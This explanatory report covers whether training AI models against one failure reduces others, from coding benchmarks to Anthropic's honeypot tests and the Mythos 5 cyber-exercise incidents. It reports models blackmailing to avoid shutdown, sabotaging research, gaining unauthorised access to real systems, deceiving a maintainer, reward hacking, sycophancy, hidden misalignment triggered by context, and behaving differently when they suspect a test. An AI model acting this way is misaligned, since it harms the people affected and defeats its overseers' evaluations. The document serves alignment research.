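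The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%, or half the rate for human patches.

The table compares test scores with acceptance rates, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate within about two standard errors of zero could easily be due to chance.

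| Comparison | Test score minus acceptance | Yearly rise in test score minus yearly rise in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that led at their release, adjusted | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn, adjusted | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx, adjusted | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
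| pytest, adjusted | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

Acceptance was clearly lower than the test score in every comparison, but the evidence that it also rose more slowly is weak. When only the leading models are included, the estimated difference in trend is a third of its standard error, and for scikit-learn, acceptance seems to have risen faster than the test score. METR calls the difference only suggestive.

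Even if acceptance really did rise more slowly than the test score, that wouldn't mean the quality of working patches had lagged behind. A patch has to pass the tests before a maintainer can accept it, so the acceptance rate is the test score multiplied by the share of passing patches that maintainers accept. METR's adjusted and unadjusted figures together imply that the test score averaged about 58% and rose by about 28 points a year. They imply an average adjusted acceptance rate of about 33%, so the share accepted was a little under three-fifths. If that share had stayed constant, acceptance would have risen by about 16 points a year, 12 fewer than the test score. The observed difference of 9.6 points is slightly smaller.

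The gap in error rates also appears when maintainers accept a constant share of passing patches. Suppose a model's test score rises from 40% to 70%, and maintainers accept 58% of its passing patches both times. Test failures then fall by 50%, from 60% to 30%, while the share of all patches that maintainers don't accept falls by only 23%, from 77% to 59%.

Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't fix the bug, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly fixing the bug. Claude Opus 4 had about the same acceptance rate as 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its rejected patches failed only on quality. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. Code quality improved across these later Anthropic models, although the multitask model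 would allow it to decline as developers reward test results. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality.

METR doesn't regard the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt at a patch, whereas human developers normally revise theirs after a review. METR expects that better prompting could resolve many of the remaining problems, such as code that ignores a project's conventions. However, the maintainers overlooked missing tests, which made acceptance easier than in a real review.

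### Newer coding models

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark based on maintainers' standards, built for Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write 150 tasks and the criteria for judging solutions. A solution scores zero if it fails any criterion that would block a merge. Ordinary tests check the solution's behavior, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. Another check runs the evaluated model's own tests on the original faulty code, where they should fail.

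One task asks for a single function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed where the function sends its text, only the first line of the warning would go to the new destination. The maintainer counted this as a reason to block the merge.

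Opus 4.8 had the best scores in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a version with 43% more blocking criteria. The new version puts more emphasis on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs and not only where the user noticed it.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
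|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Opus 5.5's score is 1.2 times Kimi K3's on the older version and 2.6 times on the newer one. The newer version's stricter criteria may have revealed differences that the older version did not detect. But its tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 67% more files, so the criteria may not be the only cause of the wider gap.

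Scores on automatic tests rose quickly over roughly the same period. SWE-Bench Pro is a harder benchmark designed to improve on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so failures fell by 74%. OpenAI then audited the benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the task never mentions and so reject correct solutions, while others check too little and accept incomplete ones. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points, so at least ten of the 80.3 points come from broken tasks. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark.

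From June 12 to July 1, 2026, a US export control directive cut off all customers from Anthropic's Fable 5. The best model still available to them, Opus 4.8, scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compared how often real projects merged Fable 5 users' patches before, during and after the suspension, with developers who had never used the model as a control group. It concluded that the higher-scoring model did not get more work done. This could reflect a gap between test scores and usefulness, but developers may also give a stronger model harder work, which would hold the merge rate steady even if the model were better.

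A merge is an imperfect standard too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches in which coding agents had tried to make software faster. Nine brought no significant improvement or made the software slower, and only about one in nine of the agents' performance fixes included a performance test. Maintainers can miss errors just as test suites can, particularly errors they could find only by running the code.

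Broader quality has still improved, at least in one maintainer's experience. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, De Icaza (2026) estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the patches he receives for his terminal emulator library. He writes that AI fixes went from wrong or superficial to roughly right within a year.

Outside coding, experts still find large weaknesses on some tasks that no program can score. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks relevant to AI research for METR. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues also found progress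 on hard-to-score tasks, so these tasks differ from automatically scored ones in how well models perform and perhaps in how fast models improve.

### Right answers and sound proofs

Mathematics allows a more direct test of whether a broader check closes the gap, because developers have moved from rewarding final answers to rewarding whole proofs.

By early 2025, leading models matched top students on the AIME, an American contest that grades only numerical answers. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) gave eleven models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require proofs. Each model tried every problem four times. Two experienced olympiad competitors graded the proofs for each problem. The best model averaged 12.6 out of 42 points, and seven of the eleven got 2.0 or less.

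The olympiad's problems are also harder than the AIME's, so the low scores don't measure the effect of the broader check alone. The proofs provide more specific evidence. Models often boxed a final answer even when the problem didn't ask for one. On one problem, the model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers meet the condition, then boxed only the number 2. Models also assumed that patterns in small cases would always hold, which can be enough to get a numerical answer but not to prove it. Petrov and colleagues attribute the boxing to reinforcement learning that bases the reward on a boxed answer. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a model with and without such a reward.

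They also asked three language models to grade the same proofs, giving them the marking scheme and a correct solution. The table shows two of these graders.

| Author of the proofs | Human graders | o4-mini as grader | o3-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | 2.0 | 6.4 | 19.3 |
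| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 23.8 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 | 19.3 |

Using o3-mini's grades as a training reward could have made proofs worse. It gave QwQ the highest score, perhaps because QwQ's simple attempts were easy to follow. Grades from o4-mini were closer to the human grades but, relative to them, gave proofs by OpenAI's models 41.3% more points than proofs by other models. A reward for whole proofs covers more than a reward for answers, but it helps only if the grader can tell a sound proof from a flawed one.

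### Training against a proof grader

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained the grader first.

1. They collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs, and an earlier DeepSeek model wrote solutions. Mathematicians scored a sample of these: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw.
2. A model learned to list the flaws in a proof and predict the mathematicians' score. A predicted score s′ earned 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the true score.
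3. This reward had a loophole. The grader could predict the right score for a flawed proof while describing flaws that didn't exist. A second model therefore learned to check whether the listed flaws were real and justified the score, and the grader's reward was multiplied by the result. The average quality of the grader's analyses, as measured by this second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.
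4. The proof-writing model then trained with GRPO on the grader's scores.

The proof-writing model also had to assess its own work. Without special training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the grader easily found flaws. Once an answer has the required format, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

where s is now the grader's score for the proof, s′ the model's own score for it, and m the quality of its self-criticism. If a proof has a fatal flaw, s is 0. A model that claims full marks for it earns nothing, while one that describes the flaw accurately and gives itself 0 earns 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

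As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to detect, so the grader needed new training data. Shao and colleagues had the grader examine each new proof many times and used the second model to check every flaw the grader reported. Each proof received the lowest score supported by enough confirmed reports, or full marks if no report was confirmed. They sent unclear cases to experts or dropped them. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely.

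Formal proof checking is another way to broaden the reward, because it covers the whole argument. The model writes its proof in a language such as Lean or Isabelle, and a program verifies every step as automatically as a unit test. Petrov and colleagues point out that this method makes little use of a model's skill with ordinary language, and that a small error can make an otherwise valid proof fail. If the reward is simply pass or fail, the model learns nothing under GRPO from a problem on which every attempt fails, whereas a trained grader can give partial credit. A formal checker also can't determine whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem, or whether a human reader could follow the proof.

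### What the proof reward contributed

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the grader used in training. DeepSeekMath-V2 also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category on 91 easier problems, but that comparison used its own final grader, which gives an advantage to a model trained to satisfy it.

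The contrast with the USA Olympiad results suggests that a broader reward can close the gap between answers and proofs, but the systems also differed in other ways. DeepSeekMath-V2 started from a newer base model. For the contests, it wrote 64 proofs per problem, analyzed each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. The models in the USA Olympiad test submitted each attempt without this kind of search.

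Proof writing had also improved before this method existed. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 12.6 on the USA Olympiad problems, against 2.0 for the original version from a few months earlier, though the newer version came out after the problems were public, which weakens the comparison. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI also scored 35 of 42 points at the 2025 IMO, as Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. DeepSeekMath-V2 only equaled them there, since the five problems it fully solved are also worth 35 points.

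The most direct sign that the proof reward mattered is the change in self-assessment. Almost all the models in the USA Olympiad test claimed to have solved problems they had failed. When DeepSeekMath-V2 failed to solve a contest problem completely, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof. Its training explicitly rewarded this, which a reward for final answers doesn't teach. Shao and colleagues don't report the comparison needed to measure the effect on the proofs themselves, which would involve training the same base model twice with equal computing power, once on final answers and once on graded proofs, and having experts mark both models' solutions to new problems.

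By July 2026, olympiad problems could no longer show a gap. A model from the Chinese company RedNote (Xiaohongshu) scored 42 out of 42 at that year's IMO, which requires complete and rigorous proofs. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026) reports that Huawei also announced a perfect score, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. According to the same article, the investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the startup Axiom Math, and all four scored 42. So many developers reached full marks on proofs within about a year that the weakness Petrov and colleagues found was clearly not permanent, but the scores alone don't show whether the improvement came from better proof rewards or from stronger models in general.

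## Whether training against one failure reduces others

Feedback never covers every error a model can make, so the value of alignment training depends partly on how much correcting some errors also reduces others. For example, a model that has stopped mentioning dogs that aren't there may have become more accurate in general, or only more careful about mentioning dogs.

### Perception and reasoning in RefoMB

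On RefoMB, RLAIF-V's broad image test, the effect of training varied by type of task. The table gives each model's trustworthiness win rate (%) against GPT-4V on the 261 tasks that Yu and colleagues held out for testing.

| Kind of task | Tasks | 7B model | 12B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained perception | 61 | 50.0 → 59.8 | 54.1 → 65.6 |
| Coarse perception | 50 | 31.0 → 46.0 | 56.0 → 55.0 |
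| Creative writing about an image | 33 | 22.7 → 39.4 | 43.9 → 54.0 |
| Reading text and formulas | 28 | 33.9 → 37.5 | 33.9 → 32.1 |
| Reasoning about relations | 38 | 36.8 → 39.5 | 35.5 → 56.6 |
| Reasoning about attributes | 32 | 42.2 → 35.9 | 48.4 → 55.7 |
| All, including 19 other reasoning tasks | 261 | 36.8 → 44.4 | 45.4 → 54.8 |

RefoMB counts colors and materials as fine-grained perception, while its attribute tasks require inferences, such as what an object is for or who a person is. The 7B model's win rate rose from 41% to 54% on the two kinds of perception combined but fell from 39% to 38% on relations and attributes combined. Training therefore seems to have improved the model's perception but not its inference.

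The 12B model shows the opposite pattern, gaining 6 points on perception (from 55% to 61%) but 15 on relations and attributes (from 41% to 56%). If perception were generally easier to improve than reasoning, both models should have gained more on perception.

The samples for each category are too small to show whether training against one failure reduces others, and only the totals are reasonably reliable. The 7B model's win rate fell on attributes by the equivalent of two tasks out of 32 and rose on relations by one task out of 38. A win rate measured on 32 tasks has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. On the 12 attribute tasks in the development set, the same model's win rate rose from 29.2% to 38.5%. The largest change in the table, the 12B model's 21 points on relations, is about eight tasks, and one change of that size among a dozen comparisons could be due to chance.

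GPT-4 also judged which answer was better overall, taking helpfulness into account. On this broader measure, the 7B model's win rate rose 2.7 points, from 15.5% to 18.2%, while its win rate for trustworthiness rose 7.6 points. The 12B model gained 9.4 points on both measures.

RefoMB does not strictly test transfer, because RLAIF-V's labeler checked claims of every kind. A strict test needs training data that leaves out the failure being tested, and the best examples of such tests come from language models.

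### Training on scenarios like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to remove one kind of misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with what the developers intend. In three fictional tests, Claude works as an autonomous agent with a strong goal and discovers an unethical way to achieve it. It can blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown in one test, sabotage research in another, and frame someone for a crime in the third. Researchers call such tests honeypots because they tempt the model to misbehave.

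The Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in scenarios that tempted them to, and Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, the behavior might have carried over from training on other skills, or the safety training might not have covered such situations. They favor the third explanation. Nearly all of the safety data at the time consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including stories about rogue AIs. This fits the finding that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

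They first tried training on scenarios much like the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of these scenarios, kept about 10,000 responses in which the model declined to misbehave, and used those responses for supervised fine-tuning of Sonnet 4. Although every example showed the right decision, the average rate of misaligned choices fell only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then generated new responses with an instruction added to the prompt, for example to act openly within society's rules and leave final decisions to humans, and removed the instruction before training. The model refused the bait in both the old and new responses, but in the new ones it more often explained its refusal in terms of ethics and values. Training on the new responses lowered the rate to about 3%, and using almost three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

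| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, bait refused | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, better-reasoned refusals | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the better-reasoned refusals | 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice, without the revision of the prompts | | 2% |
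| Ethical advice, without the final rewrite of the responses | | 19% |

Training on scenarios like the test cut the rate on that test from 22% to 1%, a relative reduction of about 95%, but did not reduce misalignment in a held-out automated audit that covers a wider range of behavior. This gap is wider than the one between 80.7% and 33.7% in RLAIF-V, and here the same lab tested the same trained models on both measures. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it disables a test that could have revealed the problem while leaving most of the problem in place.

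### Advice about other people's dilemmas

The last three rows of the table come from a data set in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. In one example, a security specialist at a power company asks how far to let automated defenses act without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold because it thinks the people responsible for the grid should set it, and it suggests automating only measures that are easy to reverse.

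Kutasov and colleagues generated this data in six steps.

1. They divided Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, into smaller sections.
2. For each section they generated situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Claude drafted the user's message.
4. Claude reviewed the draft and improved it.
5. Claude answered, under an instruction to follow the constitution.
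6. Claude reread the whole exchange next to the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to match it more closely.

Three million tokens of this material improved the honeypot score as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test, although none of it showed an AI resisting temptation. The resulting model also scored best overall on misaligned behavior in the automated audit, ahead of the original Sonnet 4 and the models trained on the smaller and larger sets of honeypot-like scenarios.

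The sixth step mattered most. Without it, the misalignment rate was 19%, almost as high as with no additional training. When the fourth step was left out, the rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full result. Kutasov and colleagues hypothesize that the data works by teaching ethical reasoning, but a rewrite can also change what the model advises, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning.

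Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the honeypots, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which was never trained on them and scored 0% on the honeypots. The two models' training differed in many other ways, so the comparison supports the experiment but is not a controlled test.

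Other data that didn't resemble the honeypots also helped. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training models on synthetic documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, together with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. In a series of runs with a smaller model, the advantage from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. But the training was not fully effective, since the trained models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, as did Opus 4.5.

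All of this evidence comes from one company's models and tests, and the researchers say they can't rule out harmful behavior in situations their tests don't cover.

### Failures that remain in particular contexts

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for such situations. They started from emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one bad habit begins to misbehave much more widely. For instance, GPT-4o may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice after being fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws.

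Researchers tried to repair models trained on bad data by training them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The repaired models gave almost no misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. The researchers then repeated the questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the context of the bad training data. With that instruction, 0.41% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it.

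With eight questions, 100 answers to each and three trained models, 0.41% is only about ten answers out of 2,400, and most of the misalignment was on two of the questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, so the repair was incomplete, but it largely carried over to the coding context.

Mixing good and bad examples in one data set hid far more misalignment. When 20% of the examples contained insecure code and the rest were good chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of the questions that included the Python instruction, and GPT-4.1 to 31.2%. Without the instruction, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1%, respectively, even when 90% of the examples contained insecure code. A developer who ran only the standard questions would conclude that the good data had almost eliminated the problem.

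The trigger can also be a topic. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The trained GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Its score on a general test of truthfulness didn't change, so this broad metric didn't detect the failure either.

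Some developers use a different remedy, called inoculation prompting. They keep the bad examples but add an instruction that asks for the bad behavior, so that the model is less likely to adopt it as a habit. Dubiński and colleagues found that this method also suppressed misalignment on the standard questions, but that harmless instructions could bring the misalignment back. After training on its own outputs instead of another model's, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers only under the exact instruction from training, and the rate fell from 21.6% to 11.6%.

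A fall in the error rate on standard questions can therefore mean that the model has learned to misbehave only in certain contexts. Similarly, a vision model might stop inventing objects in everyday photographs but still invent them in medical scans or cartoons. A test of only everyday photographs couldn't detect those remaining errors.

### One failure falls and another rises

The same training can also reduce one failure and increase another. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studied methods that train a model to give consistent answers. In one method, the model answers a neutral question and then learns to give the same answer when the user adds a misleading hint. Developers like these methods because people don't have to supply the correct answers.

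Africa and Mani gave open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters one of four failures, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. One of the failures was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The sycophantic models confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 (the correct answer is 6).

Five of the methods generate training examples from the model's own answers. The other two train the model directly to give the same answer, or to have the same internal activity, with and without a misleading cue.

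| Failure | Runs in which it fell, all seven methods | Same answer, average change | Same internal activity, average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Reliance on misleading patterns | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

A developer who measured only reward hacking would see a large success. On a separate safety test, however, compliance with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs, although the average score was still low, at 0.113, up from 0.003.

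Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes unstable behavior and strengthens stable behavior. Their sycophantic models nearly always answered with the same pattern of approval and praise, so training for agreement among answers favored that pattern. The reward-hacking models tried many tricks, so no single trick could dominate.

They also analyzed methods that generate k answers and train on the one with the highest score. If η(s) is the probability that an answer with score s is misaligned, the selected answer is misaligned with probability

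$$P(\text{misaligned}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\eta(s_{\max})\big]$$

where s_max is the highest of the k scores. If misaligned answers tend to score higher, selection makes them more common. Suppose half of a model's answers are sycophantic and these always score higher than the others. The best of three is then sycophantic 87.5% of the time, since an honest answer wins only if all three are honest.

In the experiments, however, the score usually had little relation to misalignment, so selection can't explain most of the changes. Training on the model's own answers without selection reduced reward hacking about as much. It didn't make the model more sycophantic, which suggests that selecting or revising answers contributed to the increase in sycophancy.

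Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1, but the average change in the instruction-tuned versions was −0.2, so ordinary alignment training gave strong protection against the increase. Earlier studies found that two of the consistency training methods reduce sycophancy, but Africa and Mani point out that those studies used models whose answers to neutral questions were mostly honest. Because consistency training spreads whatever the model already tends to do, developers need to know the model's stable failures before they start.

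### Clean test results and conduct elsewhere

Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the honeypots, and Anthropic also applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to later production models. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which later Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises provided by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off, as is standard in such tests.

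Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. They had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope.

The assessment describes two problems: recklessness in pursuit of the task and biased reasoning about the evidence. Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, kept concluding that the internet around it was simulated. When separate copies of the model saw each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model clearly judged the systems to be real for about 1% of its actions.

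In the honeypots, a model that resorts to blackmail to avoid a shutdown is pursuing a goal that conflicts with its developers' wishes, whereas Anthropic found no sign that the models in these incidents had any goal beyond completing the exercise. A model that reliably avoids the first kind of failure can therefore still be reckless in carrying out a task. The honeypot score was accurate for what it measured, but it covered a small part of what people would want to know about an autonomous agent.

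How often such conduct occurs depends on the situation. A search of about 481 million transcripts turned up no other case of similar severity. But *Incident Report* (August 2026), by UK AISI, a British government body that tests AI models, describes a security exercise in which such conduct was more common. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with several models and deliberately gave them internet access. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of those ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, a rate of 21%. The other models' 79 runs included one case.

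In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project and deceived its maintainer, but UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The same institute had earlier used a different test to check whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. Souly, Kirk and colleagues reported no confirmed case of sabotage in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. The models included Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, so the contrast with Mythos 5 may come from the difference in models as well as the difference in tests.

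### Whether awareness of being tested explains better scores

Newer Claude models did better when Anthropic simulated the most serious of its four incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic and the British institute disagree about why the newer models did better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The cause could be better training or greater awareness of being tested.

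In principle, awareness alone could produce a large improvement. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognizes the test, h₁ its rate of harmful actions in those runs, and h₀ its rate in the others. The measured rate is

$$M = a\,h_1 + (1-a)\,h_0$$

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test and misbehaves 20% of the time otherwise. If a new version recognizes 90% of tests instead of 20%, the measured rate falls from 16% to 2%, even though both versions behave the same in real use.

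Training on thousands of staged temptations like those in the test might teach a model to recognize when a temptation is staged. That would explain why the honeypot score improved in Anthropic's experiment and the audit results did not, but Kutasov and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They did choose models whose pretraining ended before the honeypots were publicly described, so the models couldn't have known those scenarios in advance.

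Models that know they are being tested can also behave worse than they would in real use. A model that believes its targets are simulated may attack them because it expects no one to suffer. In Anthropic's recreation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation. Their 30% result could therefore overstate how likely they would be to act this way on the real internet.

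For Mythos 5, however, such statements are a poor guide to behavior. Anthropic replayed part of the incident with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged that they might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it still took unauthorized actions in about 45%, as before. Only an explicit message that the target was a live system on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of the replays.

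Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found the same mismatch in simulated versions of the British exercise. Mythos 5 often attacked even where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It gave invalid reasons for believing the targets were simulated, and models from other companies behaved similarly. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat harmful behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

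Anthropic has some evidence that training contributed to the improvement. When it added more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning, biased reasoning became less common in an evaluation that the training hadn't covered. But a model might recognize that evaluation as a test. This awareness could explain part of the newer models' better scores, and the published experiments can't show how much.

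### What makes an improvement transfer

The strongest experimental evidence is for improving the reasons given in the training data. Kutasov and colleagues changed the responses twice while keeping the type of scenario the same. Better-reasoned refusals lowered the misalignment rate from 15% to 3%, and rewriting the advice to fit the constitution lowered it from 19% to 1%. But good reasons alone were not enough, because training on the refusals, which came from scenarios like the test, did not improve the audit results.

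A good score is more informative when the training data differs from the test. A model trained only on advice can't pass the honeypots by repeating a familiar response to a familiar scene, so whatever it has learned is more likely to apply in other situations. The difference itself doesn't seem to help the model learn, because the unrevised advice was just as different from the honeypots as the revised advice and hardly improved the score.

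Moderate evidence suggests that more varied training data helps training against one failure reduce others. Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary safety chats, left the users' messages unchanged, and added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions. Honeypot scores improved faster during training, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. The improvement was small but significant. Anthropic's result with additional alignment exercises also supports the benefit of variety, although adding exercises may also have increased the amount of training.

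The experiments with insecure code show that variety in subject matter is not enough. Training on thousands of good chats about other subjects still left some of the misbehavior in contexts that resembled the bad code. Good examples from those contexts might have removed it, but developers can supply them only if they know where the failure began.

Improvements seem most likely to transfer when the training data gives reasons that apply beyond the example and applies them in varied situations. No published experiment has varied reasons, distance and variety independently, so their relative importance is uncertain. The image studies offer little help because their models learned from preferred or corrected answers without explanations. If an answer is preferred because it doesn't mention a dog that isn't in the image, the training example still doesn't explain that the model should check the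 image before naming the next object.
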